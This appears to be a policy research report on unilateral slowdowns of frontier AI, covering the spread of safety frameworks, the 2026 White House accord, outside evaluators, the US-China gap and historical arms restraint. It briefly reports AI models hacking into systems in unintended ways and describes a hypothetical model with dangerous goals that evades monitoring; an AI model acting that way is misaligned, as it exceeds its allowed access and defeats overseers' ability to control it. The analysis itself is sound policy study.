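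Nobody has measured how much more influence a developer gains by having the best model, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can influence others without it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its most widely copied practice, in September 2023, when OpenAI had the best model.

The more a developer reduces its chance of being first, the more influence it needs over its rivals to make up for it. In the earlier example, a careful developer whose chance fell from 40% to 10% had to lower its rivals' risk from 20% to under 17% to break even. If a smaller step reduced its chance only to 35%, lowering their risk to 19.2% would be enough. Letting in outside evaluators hardly slows a developer, so even slight influence would justify it.

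### How safety policies spread

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI announced that it was working on a similar policy. It released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more signed later, and by the spring of 2025 twelve of the twenty had published something.

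A practice that started at one company therefore reached most of the industry in under two years and then became law in California, New York and the European Union. But some of this would probably have happened without Anthropic. The group that became METR had advised Anthropic on the RSP and was promoting the idea widely. The British government was also asking leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. OpenAI announced its plan during that period, so it may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic. Anthropic probably brought these policies forward by some months and gave others a model to work from, but it is much less likely that the policies would never have existed without it.

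At first, companies copied even the commitment to stop developing models that were too dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out further work on any model that stayed at the highest danger level after safeguards. At the Seoul summit, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. However, each company set its own limits, so it could choose how demanding its commitment was.

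The exceptions then spread too. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on what other developers did, and that April OpenAI added its clause about rivals. If the dates are reason to credit Anthropic with the spread of the policies, they are also reason to give it some of the blame for the spread of the exceptions. But in both cases the companies faced the same pressures at the same time, which could explain much of the pattern.

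OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is the best sign that a copied policy changed something expensive. One of OpenAI's two reasons for the pause was that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. Without a written threshold, OpenAI might still have paused because of the Hugging Face attack, but it would have had less reason to stop because of a test result.

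### From Anthropic's evaluators to the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

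| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic makes its promise, and Altman makes a similar one for OpenAI |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has started |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces a pilot with four outside organisations |
| 3 December | The six companies agree to hire an outside auditor by 31 December |

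Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one developer's promise changing another's. He promised "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) on the same day that Amodei proposed it in nearly the same words. The Hugging Face attack had put OpenAI under pressure to act, but Altman probably would not have chosen that measure on that day without Amodei's essay.

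Anthropic's influence on the accord is more doubtful. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Public companies have long supervised their accounts in a similar way. The accord also covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways, and three of the signatories had just reported such incidents. A White House looking for a quick response could have settled on outside audits without Amodei's help. His promise may have made audits easier to ask for, since two of the companies had already offered more than that.

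OpenAI then delivered less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four organisations, has access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer stay, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

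Apollo's staff can talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Employees can point out problems that an outsider would not know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027.

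In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. The accord may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to do less by giving it a lower standard to meet.

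Anthropic's own arrangement also has limits. METR had been studying the company since August, so part of the September promise was to continue and deepen existing work. Anthropic can also remove non-public information from METR's reports, as it did in November, though METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

The evaluators can still contradict the company in public, which is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's judgement in the August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Apollo has some of the same freedom. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential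 information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

The December deadlines require much less. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the commitment to hire an auditor just by signing a contract. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold a board review by the same date. So far the whole group has adopted the idea of an outside auditor, which is easy to do. Only Anthropic has come close to the harder step of letting outsiders see almost everything and publish what they conclude.

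An undemanding commitment can also reduce the pressure for a stricter one. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open turning it into law later. If politicians decide that the accord has solved the problem, Anthropic's early step will have helped postpone the regulation the company wanted.

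### Would a full pause shock governments into acting?

A developer can hire evaluators without stopping development. It would give up far more in a full pause, and some people expect a pause to have far more effect for that reason. A fictional news report posted on the forum LessWrong at the beginning of April 2026 describes how one might go.

In the story, Anthropic stops training new models and does not say when it will resume, though it keeps selling the existing ones. It explains only that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. Analysts think the announcement cuts the company's $380 billion valuation by $150–250 billion. Other AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in value in two days. Politicians who had laughed at the idea of a moratorium now want hearings, and a bill to stop data centre construction gains eight sponsors in Congress. Five countries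 call for emergency negotiations, and China's foreign ministry asks for more cooperation on safety.

Even in this hopeful version of the story, no rival pauses. Altman praises Anthropic and invites its staff to apply for jobs at OpenAI. Google DeepMind asks to hear more about the risks, and Musk makes a joke. The hope depends entirely on governments, which have only begun to talk when the story ends.

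Readers' main objection was that the fictional Anthropic offers no evidence. One reader argued that the real company would pause only over something specific and frightening enough to convince other experts, and that it would have to show them the evidence. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman with a vague statement about his candour and had to take him back within days. Governments that don't know why a company has stopped can easily conclude that it has made a mistake or is attempting a stunt.

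Another reader doubted that China worries much about extinction and thought it mainly wanted an end to American export controls. The reader also expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse once the company could no longer pay for computing power. The story's author replied that this research might need much less computing than large training runs, and guessed that the money could last six to twelve months. But the author accepted that governments would react more slowly and that so many favourable reactions were unlikely to happen together. The author also put the chance of adequate laws below one half, even if governments seriously tried to pass them, and meant the story to show only that a lone pause would have large effects.

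The reader who doubted China's interest described a more careful pause. In this scenario, Anthropic finds that its newest model has dangerous goals and could cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring no longer works. It spends several weeks trying to repair the model, using up half of a two-month lead, before it stops indefinitely. The British AI Security Institute and METR check the evidence, Anthropic presents it to the other developers, and Amodei takes a draft law to Congress.

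This version depends on rivals finding similar problems in their own models, and on Anthropic learning that they have. A third reader suggested a way for chief executives to signal privately that they would discuss a pause. The system would connect them only if at least two had signalled, so none of them would have to reveal doubts alone.

September's events give some idea of how governments react to alarm. Three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation set off calls for new rules, the White House produced the voluntary accord. A full pause might achieve more because it would be a greater shock, but the government's first response to a summer of accidents and warnings was to let the companies supervise themselves.

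A paused company would also have little time before rivals caught up. By Gan's formula, an equally strong rival four months behind would catch up in a little over three months, and legislatures rarely pass major laws that fast. Anthropic would then have to stay paused after losing its lead or resume before any law passed. A pause could still be worthwhile if Anthropic had convincing evidence of danger, since that evidence would influence rivals and governments directly. Without it, Anthropic would be giving up a lot for the chance that others correctly guess why it paused.

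### Restraint as a business strategy

A reputation for being careful helps Anthropic hire people and sell to cautious customers, so its restraint could be a business strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way. Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more. In Karpf's view, Amodei was also not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

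Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic can stay independent. Entry-level jobs at the company pay around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for one. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf replies that they are effective only because the government requires them. He thinks Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that collapsed along with its client Enron, is a better comparison.

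The companies have dealt with part of this problem. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods. But either company can end the evaluators' access at any time.

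The timing of a stock market listing reveals little about motives. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing for the sake of safety, but Basu cites reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic warned potential shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company would give this warning if it were sincere, but also if its lawyers wanted protection from later lawsuits.

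The rules a company asks for are more informative when they would hurt the company too. In November, Amodei wanted any federal AI law to let states go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had obeyed the law, which would expose Anthropic to lawsuits too. This counts against Karpf's charge, but the federal bill that Anthropic had drafted by October would have overridden a lot of state law. Amodei may have changed his mind or responded to criticism. The laws that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 should show which position is the real one.

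How Anthropic treats outside evaluators is another test of its motives. It now gives them more access than OpenAI does, and METR has used that access to publish an unwelcome finding. If Anthropic keeps the access open for another year even though its rivals haven't matched it, self-interest will be a weaker explanation. If it narrows the access, or removes more from the next report, Karpf will look right. The most convincing step would be to let an evaluator halt a training run, because Anthropic could then lose months over a decision it disagreed with.

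The race to the top works through rivals' self-interest, so it can spread any practice that helps a company recruit or sell at little cost. But delaying a model costs a company a lot, and a rival can profit from the delay instead of copying it. On the day Anthropic announced its November delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry but did not announce a delay of their own.

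## Can one country afford to slow down alone?

A country that slows all its AI developers equally has to worry only about foreign competition, which for the United States mostly means China. A leading American company that slowed down alone might have a few weeks to five months before its rivals caught up. The United States probably has longer, because Chinese developers are further behind the leading American companies than those companies are behind each other.

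### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful public measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST center that tests AI models for the American government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. By those estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

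Eight months is a better estimate of the gap than the two months that DeepSeek's own results suggested. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 scored within three points of each other on well-known mathematics tests, but on a software test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, while CAISI picked its tests before it saw any results.

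Newer Chinese models have not clearly narrowed the American lead. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, an overall score of 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor reached the level of one proprietary American model within 93 days but still trails the top ones by 11 to 12 points on a widely used index. In November, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy, put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

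CAISI compared only public models, so the real American lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, compares Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment on Horinger's roofs from satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, or about 7% of Colossus 2's. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's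 computing power.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Comparing two sites can mislead, since a country may spread its chips over many smaller sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted data centres of every kind, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compared the two countries' main AI chip designers.

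| What is compared | American figure as a multiple of the Chinese one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres | About 2.3 (56 gigawatts against 24) | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Total computing capacity | About 7 | Freedom Frequency |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 | Cottier and Bye |
| Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei produce | About 25 | Somala and Bye |

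China has plenty of buildings and electricity but too few good chips. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. The chip shortage will last longer than any slowdown now under discussion. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

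But Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, they have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is equivalent to about twelve Horingers, or nearly one Colossus 2. The Horinger comparison is therefore a better measure of China's chip industry than of what its developers can train.

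The United States has some control over how long its lead lasts. It could extend the lead by restricting foreign rentals, or shorten it by selling China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s, a later Nvidia chip, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### What open-weight models change

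Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Once one of these models matches an American model, everyone has access to the same capabilities, including people who remove the safeguards. An American slowdown could delay this only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American progress.

Open models also make slowing more expensive for American companies. Moonshot sells Kimi K3 for well below the price of the models it competes with. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American AI companies were "clearly worried" (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). If their models stopped improving for eight months, customers would have less reason to pay extra for them, and the companies would have less revenue to spend on catching up later.

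If China overtook a slower United States with open models, American developers could download the leading model the day it came out and build on it with far more chips than Chinese developers have, so losing the lead would do less harm. But a Chinese company that got ahead might stop giving its models away, and Beijing might order it to, so the United States couldn't count on that access.

### Three American views of the lead

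Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If they slow down more than that, he wrote in September, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead", which he considers a serious danger to national security.

Under this rule, an eight-month lead allows the United States eight months of delay in total, however it spreads them. If it developed AI at half speed while China kept going at full speed, China would catch up after 16 months. At three-quarters speed, it would take 32 months. In both cases, American development would by then be eight months behind where it would have been at full speed. Because China copies American methods, the United States may be able to halt completely for closer to a year, the AI Futures Project's estimate.

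In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. His own rule allows about one year at most. A two-year delay would fit the rule only if the lead grew or China slowed down too. That helps explain why he also used the essay to ask Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

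Republican leaders largely share David Sacks's view that slowing lets adversaries catch up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted companies held accountable but also wanted to stay ahead, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Any slowdown uses up some of the lead, but this is an argument against every slowdown only if each month of lead is worth more than a month of safety work, which is much harder to believe of the eighth month of lead than of the first.

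Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that would force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Such a law has no built-in limit, so China would probably take the lead within about a year if it kept going. To justify the law, supporters have to believe that AI nobody can control would be about as bad for Americans no matter who built it, and that an American halt would make such AI less likely or at least delay it.

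*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some support to the first belief. It argues that a race could end in defeat, war or humans losing control of AI, and that only defeat depends on coming second. War is a danger because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens. The paper favours one-sided American safety efforts, but that is much weaker than endorsing a one-sided ban. Sanders's approach would be easier to defend if the law let development resume when China came within a few months of the United States, though it would then be close to Amodei's.

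### How China responded

Beijing reacted to Amodei's essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The foreign ministry described his warning about China as fearmongering, days before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi (The News International, 2026, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*).

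Three Chinese researchers explained the objection in the state-run *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company stops being an ordinary business once people believe its technology will decide national security. Other experts told the paper that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

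Xiang's point is fair. Chip controls give the United States more time to slow down alone, but they make China less willing to join a slowdown. Washington can try to get both the extra time and an agreement with China, but each month it gains by holding China back may make an agreement harder to reach.

Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with new controls, so these reactions reveal little about how China would respond to a slowdown alone. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, addressed slowing itself at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He instead wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy. Gao does not set policy, but nothing in these statements suggests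 that China would slow down because the United States had. Beijing also faces little public pressure to slow down. In a Stanford survey that Wang cites, 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share.

### Is China in the same race?

Sacks's argument is strongest if China is trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" towards it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers competing in other ways, and Wang describes a government that wants AI mainly for manufacturing. Some Chinese researchers expect robots to be a better route to general intelligence than increasingly large models.

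China's different goals may partly be a matter of necessity. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies turned to "good enough" technology because American controls denied them the best chips. With more chips, they might aim for the same thing as OpenAI. They might also achieve it without aiming for it, because a company that wants the best model for running factories will build many of the same abilities. We can expect China to take longer to catch up because its goals are different, but that doesn't give us much reason to think it never would.

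China might also change its goals in response to an American slowdown. It would have less reason to race, but first place would also look easier to win.

### How much China copies

Supporters of slowing alone hope that China would slow down without American models to learn from. Wang thinks distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close "for a while". American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that this crackdown and the chip controls might cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind.

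If the gap grows during the crackdown, that will be some evidence that Chinese developers depended on copying. But it won't show how much, because the chip shortage is worsening at the same time. A better test would be whether the gap grows most in the abilities that are easiest to distil. If the gap hardly changes, it will seem less likely that slowing AI development in America would also slow it in China.

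### Would talent and money leave?

Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. Most of these advantages would remain during a slowdown of a few months. People who only want to train the largest models might leave, but China could offer them only about a seventh as much computing power, and Wang says its government has intimidated technology entrepreneurs since 2020.

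Money would be even harder to move. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years. Building elsewhere also takes time. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation, so a project started abroad because of an eight-month slowdown could open long after the slowdown ended.

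Investors would more likely cut their spending than move it elsewhere. The United States would lose some growth, but its rivals would not gain all of it. Under an indefinite ban, however, people and companies would have both the time and a good reason to rebuild abroad.

### A slower country with better locks

The AI Futures Project argues that a slower but more secure country could end up further ahead. That argument depends on how likely theft is. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

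Suppose that if the United States raced, it would be eight months ahead at some critical point, but with a 50% chance that China had stolen its best model and wiped out the lead. On average it would be four months ahead. If it instead gave up three months of its lead to improve security, and this cut the chance of theft to 10%, its average lead would be four and a half months. It would gain nothing if the chance of theft stayed above 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument works if security is bad to begin with and the delay fixes it. The only security improvements that count are those that require the delay, since companies can do plenty of security work while they train.

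A thief would also get the model without the chips to run it on. The United States could keep building data centres during a slowdown, so its advantage in computing power could grow while its lead in models shrank. It would then be better placed to speed up again than you would expect from its lead in models alone.

### Countries that are not in the lead

Britain and the members of the European Union have much less to lose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, and described the roles of Britain and Germany as marginal. If Britain banned the training of frontier models, its companies and citizens could still use American ones. The country would give up some jobs and the hope of a leading developer of its own. It would lose far more if it also restricted the use of AI.

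Sacks's objection doesn't apply to Britain, which has no lead to hand over. But for the same reason, a British ban would hardly slow frontier AI development. It would disrupt one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move much of the work to California.

These countries can influence what the leaders do more than they can change the pace of AI by slowing down themselves. The European Union can set conditions for any developer that wants European customers, and its law on risk frameworks already applies to American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the strongest models from other countries, including Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with CAISI (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Neither the EU's rules nor Britain's testing depends on having a frontier developer at home.

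A few governments could slow AI development everywhere by withholding something the leaders need. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan or the Netherlands could delay the most advanced AI more than a British or German training ban would, but it would be giving up one of its most valuable industries and defying the United States, which both rely on for security.

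## When states gave up a weapon or technology alone, did others follow?

No country has slowed AI development alone, so nobody knows how China would respond if the United States did. But states have given up other weapons and technologies without waiting for their rivals, and the archives now show much of what happened next. In the cases below, rivals followed most readily when doing so required little of them. In the worst case, the Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly did the opposite of what it required.

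### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The government destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s and converted the laboratories and factories to other work.

The decision followed an official review of whether biological weapons were worth having. According to Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a United Nations study, Nixon's scientific advisers found that the weapons acted slowly, deteriorated in storage and had unpredictable effects. The United States could already deter an attack with its nuclear arsenal. It also worried that poorer countries could easily make biological weapons, and it faced criticism at home and abroad for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon kept chemical weapons, which the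 armed forces valued more. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which recorded his decision, gave their purpose as deterrence and retaliation.

Nixon gave up biological weapons that seemed to work but that the United States did not need. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that he ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had succeeded. Tests on land and at sea had convinced the army that it could mount a large attack.

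Diplomacy moved quickly after that. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it was changing its position. A year later the two governments presented identical drafts of a treaty on biological weapons alone, and they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that they based the treaty on a British proposal but removed two important parts, a ban on research and on-site inspections.

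A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually ran 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs that decision largely from interviews with scientists who worked on the programme, because the Soviet records are still secret. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the West in genetic engineering and concluded that promising weapons was the surest way to get money. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His main military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general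 who ran the existing programme.

Some defence officials thought a nuclear power had no use for biological weapons, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had only moved their programme into companies and universities.

American agencies had made that claim easier to believe. The FBI and the army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons since 1965. After November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. In a 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that such stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ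 warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that, judging from his interviews, the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

True information didn't persuade the Soviet side either. In August 1972 the Americans showed former weapons buildings that they were converting for cancer research to the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, who complained that the visit was superficial. The director of a Russian research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. The West was no better at checking on the Soviet Union. It got its first inside account in 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

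The United States lost little by giving up its biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union cheated on the ban for two decades, because the United States could still have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

### Two attempts to stop nuclear testing

In July 1985, four months after taking power, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. He extended the moratorium several times, but the United States never joined it, and it ended after the United States tested a weapon in February 1987.

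Gorbachev said he wanted to get arms negotiations moving. He also had a military reason, because a joint halt would have slowed American work on missile defence. President Ronald Reagan saw the proposal as propaganda, partly because Gorbachev had told him about it only a day before announcing it on television. American officials also remembered that an earlier Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed three years later.

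The United States was also in the middle of modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had completed its tests and that the Americans could not "catch up to them" if both countries stopped testing.

The American government said it needed better ways to verify any limits on testing. It had invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada with any instruments they wanted, according to a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985). That same month Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors, which Time described as a break with 25 years of Soviet refusals. But Reagan then decided the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Better verification alone would therefore not have persuaded him to stop testing.

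In a secret memo from December 1986, published as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), Soviet officials wrote that the moratorium had been very valuable politically. But the United States had held 23 tests in the meantime, and they warned that waiting any longer "might cause harm to our security". They recommended resuming tests after the first American test of 1987, at about the same rate as before, to keep the goodwill the moratorium had earned. They also proposed timing the announcement for the Western media's end-of-week coverage. Reagan was evidently right that the Soviet Union wanted publicity, but the memo also shows that its officials considered the halt a real sacrifice.

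By September 1987 the Soviet Union had tested 16 times since the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. But in the same week, the American and Soviet governments agreed to start full negotiations on testing. In 1988 they measured each other's explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped bring this about, but Gorbachev was making many other concessions at the time, so it is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed.

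Gorbachev had more success in October 1991, when he announced a new one-year moratorium on nuclear testing as part of his reply to America's withdrawal of many nuclear weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, later extended it. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on the physicist Frank von Hippel, report that the moratorium prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill to suspend testing. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill in October 1992, although his administration had opposed it. The law also banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date.

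By then the Cold War was over, and both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. The United States had also carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, according to War on the Rocks, while China had carried out fewer than 40. If every country had stopped testing, the United States would have kept that advantage.

China held seven more tests between the American halt and July 1996. President Bill Clinton had said he would continue the moratorium as long as nobody else tested, but he continued it even after China tested in October 1993. France had stopped in April 1992, before the United States, but held six more tests in 1995 and 1996. All five established nuclear powers then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. France and China had behaved somewhat like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who keeps racing while the leader waits and stops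 only after catching up. They never came close to the American number of tests, but they finished the ones they wanted before they signed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996. Even so, *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that by 2019 no nuclear-armed state was testing, for the first time since the nuclear age began.

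A moratorium on nuclear testing can break down over very small explosions, which seismic stations around the world may miss even though they can detect most underground tests. In 2019 the head of America's Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably breaking the rule against any explosion at all, which Russia denied (Kimball, 2019, *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*). *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) cites State Department findings against Russia and possibly China to support an American response. President Trump called for new tests in late 2025, but the energy secretary then said the country was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

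### The pledge not to blow up satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, air or sea. Russia had destroyed a satellite in such a test five months earlier, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States had more satellites at risk from such debris than any other country. It gave up almost nothing by making the pledge, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and it could still keep the missiles and test them without hitting anything.

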